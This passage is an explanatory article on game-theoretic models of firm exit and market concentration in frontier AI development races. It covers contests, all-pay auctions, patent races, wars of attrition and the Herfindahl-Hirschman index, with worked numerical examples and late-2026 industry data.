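# Game-theoretic models of exit and concentration in multi-firm AI development races

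## What the models describe and the terms they use

Game-theoretic models of exit and concentration describe an industry in which several firms race to build the most capable AI and some drop out. Modellers use them to study whether one firm's exit calms the race or makes another firm much stronger. A firm with fewer close rivals may feel less pressure to hurry or to cut back on safety testing. But if most of the departing firm's researchers, chips and customers go to the leader, the other firms may have to spend more to keep up, or may drop out too. No model settles the question in general. The modeller has to specify who leaves, why, and who takes over the departing firm's resources and customers, and the answer usually depends on those assumptions.

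A developer here means a firm that trains its own general-purpose AI models, which excludes the far more numerous companies that build products on someone else's. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Exit is a developer's lasting departure from frontier development. A firm can exit by closing, selling itself, changing its business or choosing to stop. Even a profitable company exits if it gives up training its own models and resells a rival's. Survivors are the developers that remain in the race after others exit.

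### A game with two developers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines game theory as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. In a race model the players are mostly developers, though a modeller can add investors, suppliers or governments. A strategy is a player's complete plan for every situation that could arise, including those the player expects never to reach. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Modellers often use profit, but the number can also include prestige or the fear of a catastrophe. The choice matters for AI because some developers may have goals other than profit. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, read OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' returns and left the remaining profit to a non-profit body, as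 a sign that the firm was not acting solely to maximise profit.

A simple example has two developers, a leader and a follower. The follower moves first and either stays in the race or exits. If it stays, the leader then keeps its ordinary training budget or doubles it. The payoffs below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The follower gets 2 if it exits because it can sell its assets.

| Follower's move | Leader's move | Follower's payoff | Leader's payoff |
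|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | none needed | 2 | 12 |
| Stays | Keeps ordinary budget | 4 | 6 |
| Stays | Doubles budget | −3 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the leader announces that it will double its budget if the follower stays. This threat and the follower's exit form a Nash equilibrium. A follower that expects the doubling gets 2 by leaving and −3 by staying, and the leader gains nothing by changing its plan, because it never has to carry the plan out once the follower leaves. Staying and the ordinary budget also form a Nash equilibrium, because the follower gets 4 by staying instead of 2 by leaving, and the leader gets 6 with its ordinary budget instead of 2 by doubling it. Since the follower leaves in one equilibrium and stays in the other, Nash equilibrium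 alone does not predict whether it will exit.

Backward induction removes the ambiguity. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines it as starting from the last moves in the game, finding the best choice at each, and then working back through the earlier moves, taking those later choices as given. Here the leader moves last. If the follower has stayed, the leader gets 6 by keeping the ordinary budget and 2 otherwise, so it keeps that budget whatever it announced. The follower foresees this and stays, because staying gives it 4 and leaving gives it 2. Economists call such an outcome subgame perfect, which means that the players' remaining strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point at which play could continue, including points the players never reach. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits the economist Reinhard Selten's work on perfection with laying the foundations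 for excluding unreasonable equilibria, including some that rest on threats.

A small change to the game makes the threat believable. The doubled budget now consists of extra chips that cost 5, and the leader signs a contract for them before the follower decides, with payment due whether or not it uses them. If the follower stays, the leader gets 6 − 5 = 1 by leaving the chips idle and 2 by using them, so it will use them. The follower foresees this and leaves, which gives it 2 instead of the −3 it would get by staying. Even if the chips then stand idle, the leader gets 12 − 5 = 7, compared with 6 without the contract, so it gains by signing. The follower has the same prospects in both versions and leaves only because its rival signed the contract. When judging a model of exit, it is therefore useful to check early which spending the firms have already committed and who can see it.

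To check that strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a finite game with many decision dates, it is enough to confirm that no firm can gain by departing from its strategy at any single decision and then returning to it. Plain backward induction also requires that each firm can observe its rivals' earlier moves, which is harder to satisfy. Developers publish some of their chip contracts but keep most of their training runs private, so a modeller who uses this method leaves out much of the guessing firms must do about their rivals.

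### The developers in late 2026

Real developers differ most in where their money comes from. Some are arms of large technology groups. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) stresses that Google owns the whole chain: the chips, the cloud service, the models, and the search engine and phones through which people use them. Meta and SpaceX also have frontier laboratories, though Pejic gives their models little weight in the market. Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other firms' models. A laboratory inside such a group can lose money for as long as the parent will cover the losses.

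OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earn most of their income from AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two firms' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Both still rely on outside capital. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its November stock-market listing and an accompanying private placement, by Pejic's count, while OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). They also rent nearly all their hardware, some of it from competitors. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, list Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among their cloud providers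 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

A third source of competition is developers that release open weights, which Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) describes as trained models that anyone may download and run. Many of the best known are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Amazon became an open-weight developer on 1 December 2026, when it released a model called Ergo. Revenue is a poor guide to how much these firms matter, because they give away something close to what their rivals sell. Korinek and Vipra attributed Meta's earlier decision to give away its Llama models partly to its reliance on advertising, which meant that free models did not undercut its main income.

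Much of the theory of exit concerns medium-sized developers, which bear the costs of frontier development but lack the revenue or outside businesses of the largest firms.

### Four things that can concentrate

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of something, which in an AI race can be revenue, compute, skilled staff or capability. Two observers can disagree about which firms lead without either being wrong if they are considering different things. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI after comparing model scores, revenue, valuations and compute commitments. Eight days later, Pejic called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google, thinking mainly about access to capital and control of the supply chain.

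Revenue is the easiest to count, but each firm's share depends on how the market is defined. Pejic reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through programming interfaces, nearly double OpenAI's share, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Google looks like a distant third in the business figures partly because it bundles much of its AI into its office software and cloud service instead of selling it separately.

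Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that firms use to train and run AI models, and the firms that use it often do not own it. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute in its data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use was much more dispersed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier laboratories with the most compute together probably used less than half. A game-theoretic model that assumes a developer owns its compute and can sell it on exit will not accurately describe a firm that rents its compute.

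Skilled staff are harder to count and can leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the firm Zeki on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Since 2022 the number in these roles had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, with the first two starting from much smaller bases. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and many more employers. It found that the top tenth of hiring firms took 73% of AI staff who changed employer in 2022, up from about 56% in 2010. However, the leading firms changed more often in AI hiring than in hiring for other jobs. In the United States about 73% of the most central firms in the AI hiring network kept that position from one year to the next, against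 about 90% in the network for other jobs. This study's data end in 2022 and include employers such as Walmart and General Motors, so they describe the market for AI skills in general and are only loosely relevant to the few hundred people for whom frontier laboratories compete. Still, they give modellers reason to doubt that a lead in hiring lasts by itself.

Laboratories can have models of nearly equal capability but very different numbers of users and amounts of revenue. Korinek and Vipra found that by November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, which had no equal a year earlier. In a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, the top model would have beaten the fourth-placed one only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. Two years later, Parekh puts the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI level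 at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, in a period when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

Capability is also better measured in time than in shares, because test scores do not add up to a total of which a firm could hold 30%. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first reached the scores of today's best open models. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical lag at about four months in September. Both sources compare public models, so they understate the lead of a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model.

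A firm that holds one of these resources can more easily get the others, which is why a single exit can matter so much. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that large technology companies can effectively pick winners because they control computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution. The link was looser than that argument may suggest in the 43 role-played races described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), where players stood in for governments and AI companies. All the players tried to gather researchers, compute and data, yet several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. These findings are the recollections of three people who ran the game, which had its own rules, so they are better evidence of how people reason in a race than of how a real race would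 end.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and a five-firm industry

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is near 0 when many small firms divide a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the HHI rises both when the number of firms falls and when their sizes grow more unequal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, American competition agencies generally regard a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

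In a hypothetical industry, five developers, A to E, have combined yearly revenue of $100 billion, so each firm's revenue in billions of dollars is also its percentage share. None of the five represents a real company.

| Firm | Yearly revenue ($ billion) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 25 | 625 |
| C | 15 | 225 |
| D | 12 | 144 |
| E | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | HHI = 2,658 |

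This industry is highly concentrated by the agencies' standard, but so is any industry of five firms. Even five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000, according to a note in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. For a race with so few entrants, the change in the index after an exit or a merger is more useful than the label. If two firms with shares a and b merge and keep all their customers, the HHI rises by 2ab. A merger of D and E would add 2 × 12 × 8 = 192 points, raising the HHI to 2,850.

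Two industries with nearly the same HHI can also be very different races. The Department of Justice gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an HHI of 2,600. That is within 60 points of the invented industry's HHI, but the Department's example has two equal leaders, while the invented industry has one firm well ahead of the others. Reporting only the HHI leaves out the size of the lead, which is the fact most likely to decide how the leading firms behave.

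The total used to calculate market shares matters just as much. Epoch AI's central estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 give an HHI of about 2,220 if the total includes only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's laboratory. OpenAI contributes about 810 of those points. If the total were all the AI compute in the world, OpenAI's share would be 10% to 15% and would contribute 100 to 225 points. The revenues of firms A to E also do not determine their compute, staff or capability. The modeller has to set those separately, and firm E could have the smallest revenue and the best model.

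The modeller first sets up the race, with its prize, costs and entrants, because without them no firm has a reason to stay or leave. The next step is to work out which firm leaves and when. The modeller can then follow that firm's assets to the survivors. After that, the modeller adds a shock to test whether the same firm would still leave. A shock is a sudden outside change in demand, funding, input supply or law that lowers a firm's value or cash. The effects on speed and safety come later because they depend on the survivors' position after these steps. The last step is to check the model against the record of real companies.

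## Setting up the race and finding who takes part at all

Economists call such a race a contest, a game in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover to win a prize or a share of it. A modeller must specify the prize, the possible entrants, each entrant's cost of effort, and a rule that turns everyone's effort into chances of winning. The rule largely determines how many firms take part. Two standard rules give different numbers of competitors even when the firms are otherwise identical.

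Effort stands for whatever moves a developer towards the prize, such as a unit of useful research and training. Its cost differs between firms. A developer that designs its own chips may pay less per unit than one that rents them. Firms can also value the prize differently, for example because one already owns a search engine through which it could sell the winning model. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) shows that only the ratio of cost to value affects a firm's choice of effort. Doubling the value a firm places on the prize therefore has the same effect on its effort as halving its unit cost. In the examples below, all firms value the prize equally and only their costs differ.

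### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each unit of effort bought one ticket. Many economists call it a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Let V be the value of the prize, xᵢ the effort of firm i, cᵢ its cost per unit of effort, and X the effort of all firms together. Firm i's expected profit is

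V · xᵢ/X − cᵢxᵢ

The fraction xᵢ/X can also represent a firm's share of a divided market. A firm that cares only about its average profit values a 30% chance of the whole market as much as a guaranteed 30% share, so the same algebra covers both cases.

An extra unit of effort raises the firm's share at the rate (X − xᵢ)/X². The firm keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

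V(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ

With sᵢ for the share xᵢ/X, this becomes sᵢ = 1 − cᵢX/V. The shares of the n active firms must add up to 1, so total effort is X = V(n − 1)/C, where C is the sum of the active firms' unit costs. Putting that back into the expression for the share gives

sᵢ = 1 − cᵢ(n − 1)/C

A firm whose share would be zero or negative stays out. To find the active firms, the modeller starts with the two lowest-cost firms and adds the others in order of increasing cost, recalculating n and C each time, until the next firm's share would not be positive. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the contest for any number of unequal firms. The contest has exactly one equilibrium, so the modeller does not have to choose between rival predictions, as in the leader-and-follower game above.

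Suppose the prize is worth 100 and four firms, numbered from the cheapest, have unit costs of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2. If all four took part, their unit costs would sum to C = 5.9 and Firm 4's share would be 1 − 2.2 × 3/5.9 = −0.12, so it stays out. For the other three, C is 3.7, and their shares are 46%, 35% and 19%.

Total effort in this equilibrium is about 54, so an outsider's first unit of effort would give it roughly a 1/54 chance at a prize worth 100. That chance is worth 1.85. Firm 4's cost per unit of effort is 2.2, so it does better by staying out, even if it has plenty of cash and a working product.

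Each active firm's profit is V times the square of its share, or about 21, 12 and 4 here. The HHI is also a sum of squared shares, so in a lottery contest the firms together keep a fraction of the prize equal to the HHI divided by 10,000. With an HHI of 3,703, they keep 37% of the prize and spend the other 63% competing for it.

Suppose Firm 1 finds a cheaper way to train its models and its unit cost falls to 0.7. The shares become 59%, 29% and 12%. Firm 3's own costs have not changed, but its profit drops from 3.6 to 1.4. It leaves only when Firm 1's cost reaches 0.3, which makes C 3.0 and Firm 3's share 1 − 1.5 × 2/3 = 0. Firm 1 therefore has to cut its original costs by 70% to remove a rival whose costs were initially only 50% higher than its own. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the rule that, among three firms with equal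 valuations, the weakest stays out if its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two. Here 1.5 equals 0.3 + 1.2.

The lottery contest is also forgiving in that firms shrink before they leave. In an example from Franke and colleagues, four players with costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 all take part, but the last one stays out if its cost is 4.5. By the formula above, its share at a cost of 4 was only 4%, so its absence barely affects the others. At least two firms are also always active, a property that *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates for online competitions. A firm with no active rival would cut its effort almost to nothing, and another firm could then get a good chance of winning with very little effort.

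A modeller can make the contest harsher by raising each firm's effort to a power r before working out the shares. In the lottery contest, where r = 1, a firm that makes twice the effort of its only rival wins 67% of the time. With r = 2, it wins 80% of the time. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that when r is at most 1, a firm reduces its effort smoothly to zero as total effort rises. When r exceeds 1, the firm can drop from substantial effort to none in a single jump, and over some range total effort alone does not determine whether it takes part. A modeller who believes that doubling a training budget more than doubles the odds of winning should therefore expect sudden exits and less certainty about which firms will leave.

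### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, the lottery contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins and the losers don't recover theirs. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, work out all of its equilibria when every firm knows every other firm's costs and valuation. In each equilibrium, firms randomise their efforts, because a rival that knew a firm's effort could beat it by spending slightly more.

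In the same four-firm example, Firm 1 could make at most 100 units of effort without losing money, even if it were certain to win. The limits for Firms 2, 3 and 4 are 83, 67 and 45. In equilibrium, Firm 1 picks an effort at random between 0 and 83, because Firm 2 will never go higher. Firm 2 makes no effort one time in six and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Firms 3 and 4 never take part. Firm 3 could guarantee a win only with 83 units, which would cost it 125 for a prize of 100, and at any lower effort it would lose too often to cover its costs.

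Firm 1 wins 58% of the time and Firm 2 wins 42%. On average, Firm 2's winnings just cover its spending, so its expected profit is zero, while Firm 1's is about 17. The table compares the two rules as Firm 1's cost falls.

| Firm 1's unit cost | Lottery contest: shares of Firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 (%) | All-pay auction: chances of Firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46, 35, 19, 0 | 58, 42, 0, 0 |
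| 0.7 | 59, 29, 12, 0 | 71, 29, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | 80, 20, 0, 0 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 |

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal valuations to explain why so few groups take part in contests for political influence, and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. This could also help explain why few firms pay the enormous training bills in AI, but the two-firm result requires a clear ranking of firms by cost. Baye and colleagues, correcting an earlier claim that only two contestants would ever be active, show that if Firms 2 and 3 had the same costs, there would be infinitely many equilibria, including some in which both took part. The identity of the two firms can also be uncertain when there are spillovers, meaning that one contestant's effort directly changes another's payoff. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) finds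 cases with several equilibria in which different pairs of firms compete, so a modeller who is sure that two firms will remain may still be unable to say which two.

The assumption that every firm knows its rivals' costs is even harder to defend. Developers do not publish what a unit of progress costs them, and a firm that does not know it ranks third has no reason to behave as Firm 3 does in the model. The two-firm result is probably best treated as an extreme case.

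### Races in steps

In both contests, each firm chooses its effort once. Real developers learn something about their rivals as they go and can speed up, slow down or give up. Economists first studied this problem in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, begin with two firms that cannot speed up their research. Each firm's chance of making the discovery in any month depends only on how long it has been working. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research to the end, but not for two firms', and one firm starts slightly earlier. If both kept going, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against an active rival. From that date it would never leave, so the late starter would have to.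 By backward induction, the late starter foresees this and quits at the outset, even if it is only one day behind and almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first. If the patent were valuable enough for both firms to expect a profit from racing to the end, both would stay.

The late starter gives up because it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues define leapfrogging as a follower overtaking the leader in progress, rather than just getting lucky at the end. They show two ways the possibility of leapfrogging can keep a follower in the race.

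One approach is to split the race into stages, so that firms need a preliminary invention before they can start on the final product. If the follower makes it first, the former leader may drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower quits immediately, stays until a certain date, or stays throughout unless the leader completes the first stage early enough. For AI, the preliminary invention might be a new training method that makes much of the leader's experience obsolete.

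The other is a delay in information, so each firm sees its rival's progress only up to the previous period. In this version, each firm chooses in every period whether to stop, take one step or sprint two steps, and sprinting costs more than twice as much as a single step. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. Firms that are level and not too far from the finish both sprint. With a gap of one step, the outcome is uncertain.

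Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 8 and a sprint costs 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both arrive in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader were sure to take the single step, the follower could sprint and pay 20 for an even chance of 100. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for a sprint it did not need. So both firms randomise. The leader sprints 60% of the time, while the follower quits 76% of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower's expected profit is zero and the leader's is 80, although the leader is only one step ahead.

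Making the patent more valuable does not induce a firm that is two steps behind to compete. Halving the delay before firms see each other's progress also halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. If firms could see each other's progress instantly, even the smallest lead would drive the follower out. A rule that made AI developers disclose their progress promptly could therefore cause laggards to give up sooner in a race like this one.

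Once the laggard's chances are poor enough, there may be little real competition in the race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would if it were alone, and that the rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. The presence of two entrants at the start therefore doesn't show that competition is driving the pace.

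Firms that fall behind give up less completely when progress is uncertain. Harris and Vickers's later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), shows that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reach a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up. The follower's reduced effort, which economists call discouragement, suggests that a lead will tend to grow, but Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, identify several effects that bear on whether it does. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' joint payoffs. A modeller therefore cannot assume that a developer that has fallen behind will fall further behind.

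### Choosing a form for AI

The all-pay auction and the simplest patent race both assume a single prize that one firm wins. A lottery contest fits more easily with a market that several firms share. *Search Contests* (2026) mentions AI laboratories as a case where the prize is not fixed and more than one firm can profit, but it assumes a fixed prize to keep the mathematics simple. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn revenue without having had to win outright, which supports the paper's description of AI laboratories.

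Large current revenue does not rule out a much larger prize later. In the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), firms earn a small benefit each round and the winner gets a large prize at the end. Dividing the prize by the number of rounds shows which is bigger. With the paper's prize of 10,000 and benefit of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a 100-round race and outweighs the benefit. In a million-round race, it is worth 0.01 per round and firms care mainly about current income. The same firms behave differently in the two cases, including on safety. Whether AI has a decisive prize therefore depends partly on how soon someone could win it.

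Evidence for a decisive prize would include customers deserting the second-best model within weeks, or a laboratory using its unreleased models to pull steadily further ahead. The available usage data suggest that the prize is not decisive. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied LM Arena, where people vote between pairs of models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. They found that the frontier had become more crowded and usage more spread out across developers. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may spread their spending more than a typical business would.

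Raman and colleagues also give a reason a market might support more firms than either contest above predicts. In their model, developers compete on several capabilities at once, such as mathematics and coding. In one example with two developers and two capabilities, each developer is four times as productive in one capability and puts all its investment there. A firm with high costs overall could survive this way if it were good enough at something its rivals neglected, a possibility that is excluded when a model gives each firm a single unit cost.

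It is harder to judge how well firms can see each other's progress. Anyone can test a released AI system, which supports game-theoretic models in which small leads discourage rivals. But most training runs are private, so a laggard can reasonably hope that it is closer than it looks, or that it can catch up before the leader notices. A modeller could try to estimate the delay before firms see a rival's progress from how long laboratories take to respond to one another's advances. Until someone does, including a delay seems safer than assuming that firms observe each other perfectly.

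Fast copying also keeps laggards close. Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail, which fits the short lag of the best open-weight models. But the later data leave out developers that fell behind and stopped releasing models, which makes catching up look easier than it was. Copying also differs from leapfrogging, because a developer that reliably reaches the leader's old position a few months later is never the favourite. In the 1983 models, such a firm quits. It may still stay if it can earn enough from being second, or if a parent company has other reasons to fund it.

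There is no race if laboratories can copy each other fast enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal version of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead and there is no lead to compete for. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and leave out some research.

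### When the assumption produces the result

Suppose a modeller enters Firms 1 to 4 in an all-pay auction and reports that AI development will narrow to two firms and end with one. Both results follow from the auction's rule that a single winner takes the whole prize. With the same firms, costs and prize, a lottery contest leaves three firms sharing the market. Readers who see concentration presented as a finding should therefore check whether the modeller assumed that the winner takes everything.

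It would also be a mistake to use a lottery contest to show that AI will escape monopoly, because a lottery contest with at least two entrants always keeps at least two of them active. Other models fix the number of firms directly. Gan assumes three laboratories, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume two. Both papers study how far or how fast firms push the technology. A fixed number of firms is a reasonable simplification for that purpose, but it means that neither paper is evidence about how many developers will remain.

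The steepness of the contest needs the same scrutiny. In Gan's model, a laboratory's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives, with a sensitivity that plays much the same role as r. Gan sets this sensitivity, rather than measuring it, so that the laboratories choose to put half their compute into research, and that half is itself an assumption. The paper reports that this approach fails if the period of rapid AI progress lasts less than about 13 months, because no sensitivity then reproduces the assumed half.

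Modelling the same firms under more than one rule shows which results depend on the choice of rule. In this example, Firm 4 stays out under both rules, and Firm 2 does worse under both when Firm 1's costs fall. Firm 3 is a serious competitor under one rule but stays out under the other, so predicting what happens to it requires evidence about the prize as well as its costs.

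## Working out which losing firm quits first, and when

Firms in a race can all lose money in a market that would support fewer of them. Each loses money by staying but would gain if a rival left first, so each has a reason to wait. Economists call this a war of attrition, a type of game that biologists first developed to study conflicts between animals. The models below concern firms that leave for commercial reasons, since a firm that stops because it thinks the technology is dangerous has different payoffs.

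### Two identical firms

Suppose two developers each lose k per quarter while both stay in the market. Once one leaves, it gets nothing further, and the other gains V, the present value of having the market to itself. Both firms know k and V.

A firm that waits a short time dt pays k·dt. If its rival's hazard of quitting is h, the firm wins the prize during that time with probability h·dt, so waiting brings in hV·dt on average. If this exceeded the cost, the firm would certainly wait, and if it fell short, the firm would leave now. The firm is willing to randomise between the two only if they are equal:

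k = hV, so h = k/V

When both firms randomise, each therefore quits at rate k/V. If each firm loses $2 billion a quarter and the prize is $20 billion, that rate is 0.1 per quarter, so a given firm has just under a 10% chance of quitting in a given quarter. The combined rate for the two firms is 0.2, so the first exit comes after five quarters on average. Half of these wars end within three and a half quarters, but about one in seven lasts longer than ten.

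The two firms lose 2 × 2 × 5 = $20 billion between them on average, which equals the whole prize. The hazard stays the same however long the fight has lasted. A firm that has already lost $10 billion can't get it back by leaving, so it faces the same choice as on the first day, and in this model its heavy losses don't indicate that it is about to quit.

For the same reason, k should include only the costs a firm would save by leaving. If a developer must pay for a chip contract whether or not it leaves, and can't rent the chips to anyone else, the contract adds nothing to k. A modeller who takes k from a developer's reported losses may therefore overstate how much the developer would gain by leaving.

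The model has other equilibria even when the firms are identical. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, work out all of them for two players. In some, one firm leaves immediately because it expects the other to stay, and the other stays because it expects the first to leave. In others, one firm leaves at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both randomise from then on. So when the firms are identical and have full information, the model can't predict which one will leave, and it gives the five-quarter average only if both are assumed to randomise.

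A model in which unequal firms randomise when they quit will get the order of exit backwards, because the firm with more to gain is more likely to quit first. Suppose the prize is worth $40 billion to Firm A and $20 billion to Firm B, and each loses $2 billion a quarter. Firm A's quit rate has to keep Firm B indifferent between staying and quitting, so it is 2/20 = 0.1 per quarter. Firm B's has to keep Firm A indifferent, so it is 2/40 = 0.05. Firm A therefore quits at twice the rate and loses two times out of three. Levin (2004) points out this oddity in *Wars of Attrition* and suggests that an equilibrium in which the firm with the smaller prize leaves immediately may be more realistic.

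### Firms that do not know each other's costs

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, get a more sensible order of exit by assuming that each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. There is some chance that a firm's cost is low enough for it to make money even while both stay, in which case it never leaves. Firms with higher costs leave earlier. The longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to be a low-cost firm, so each firm grows more pessimistic. The chance of facing a rival that will never leave also reduces the many equilibria to one.

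Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, use a simplified version. Each firm earns R₂ per period while there are two firms and R₁, a larger amount, once it is alone. Let C be the cost per period of a firm that is just about to leave, and r the interest rate. Waiting costs this firm C − R₂ per period. If its rival leaves, it earns R₁ − C in every later period, which is worth (R₁ − C)/r today. It leaves when

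C − R₂ = h(R₁ − C)/r

This is k = hV again, with the firm's own loss and prize filled in. Here h comes from the rival's cost rather than from firms randomising. It is the chance that this cost is just high enough to make the rival leave in the next moment, given that it has stayed until now.

Oprea and colleagues also tested the theory in a laboratory, where nearly 200 people played about 3,800 of these games for money. A player earned 100 points per second while sharing the market and 400 alone, and the game had a 1% chance of ending each second. In half of the sessions, costs ranged from 95 to 405, so fewer than 2% of players could profit while sharing. In the other half, costs ranged from 40 to 460, and about 14% could. Players in the sessions with the wider range should leave sooner because they are more likely to face a rival who will never leave. By the equation above, a player with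 a cost of 200 should hold out for about 87 seconds with the narrower range and 63 with the wider one.

The players came close to these predictions. Once they had some experience, and in rounds long enough to test the theory, the higher-cost player left first in 76% of rounds and the lower-cost player in 18%, while the other 6% ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and players left sooner in the second group, as predicted. The stakes were small and the games were short, but the results show that people can behave as the model predicts without solving its equations.

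The assumption of private costs fits AI developers well, but the simplified version also assumes that both firms' costs come from the same range, which is less realistic. It is publicly known that Google designs its own chips and Anthropic rents much of its hardware, so rivals begin with different beliefs about each firm's costs. The survivor may also gain much less than a monopoly. If one of five developers quits, V depends on how many of its customers each survivor gets.

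Costs can also change during the fight, as in Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), where they depend on randomly varying conditions that both sides can see. There is again one equilibrium, in which each side gives up once conditions become bad enough for it, and both continue while conditions are between those two points. For developers, these conditions might include the price of chips or investors' willingness to fund losses. One side can also give up part of the prize, which may help it if this weakens the other side's reason to fight more than its own. For example, a laboratory might leave consumer products to a rival and keep selling to businesses.

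### A shrinking market

A firm's size, as well as its costs, can determine whether it leaves first. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found that, in industries with falling demand, the larger of two firms with the same unit costs leaves first. A small example shows why. A large firm makes 3 units a year and a small firm makes 1, each at a cost of 2 per unit. The price equals a demand level D minus the total number of units for sale. D starts at 8 and falls by 1 a year.

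| Firms in the market | Price | Demand level below which they lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Both | D − 4 | 6 |
| Large firm alone | D − 3 | 5 |
| Small firm alone | D − 1 | 3 |

Once demand falls to 5, the large firm would lose money even without a rival, so it leaves by then at the latest. The small firm would then have two years of profit on its own, worth 2 in total. Sharing the market while demand falls from 6 to 5 would lose it only 0.5, so it is sure to stay. The large firm foresees that it can't outlast the small firm, so it leaves as soon as demand reaches 6 and both begin to lose money.

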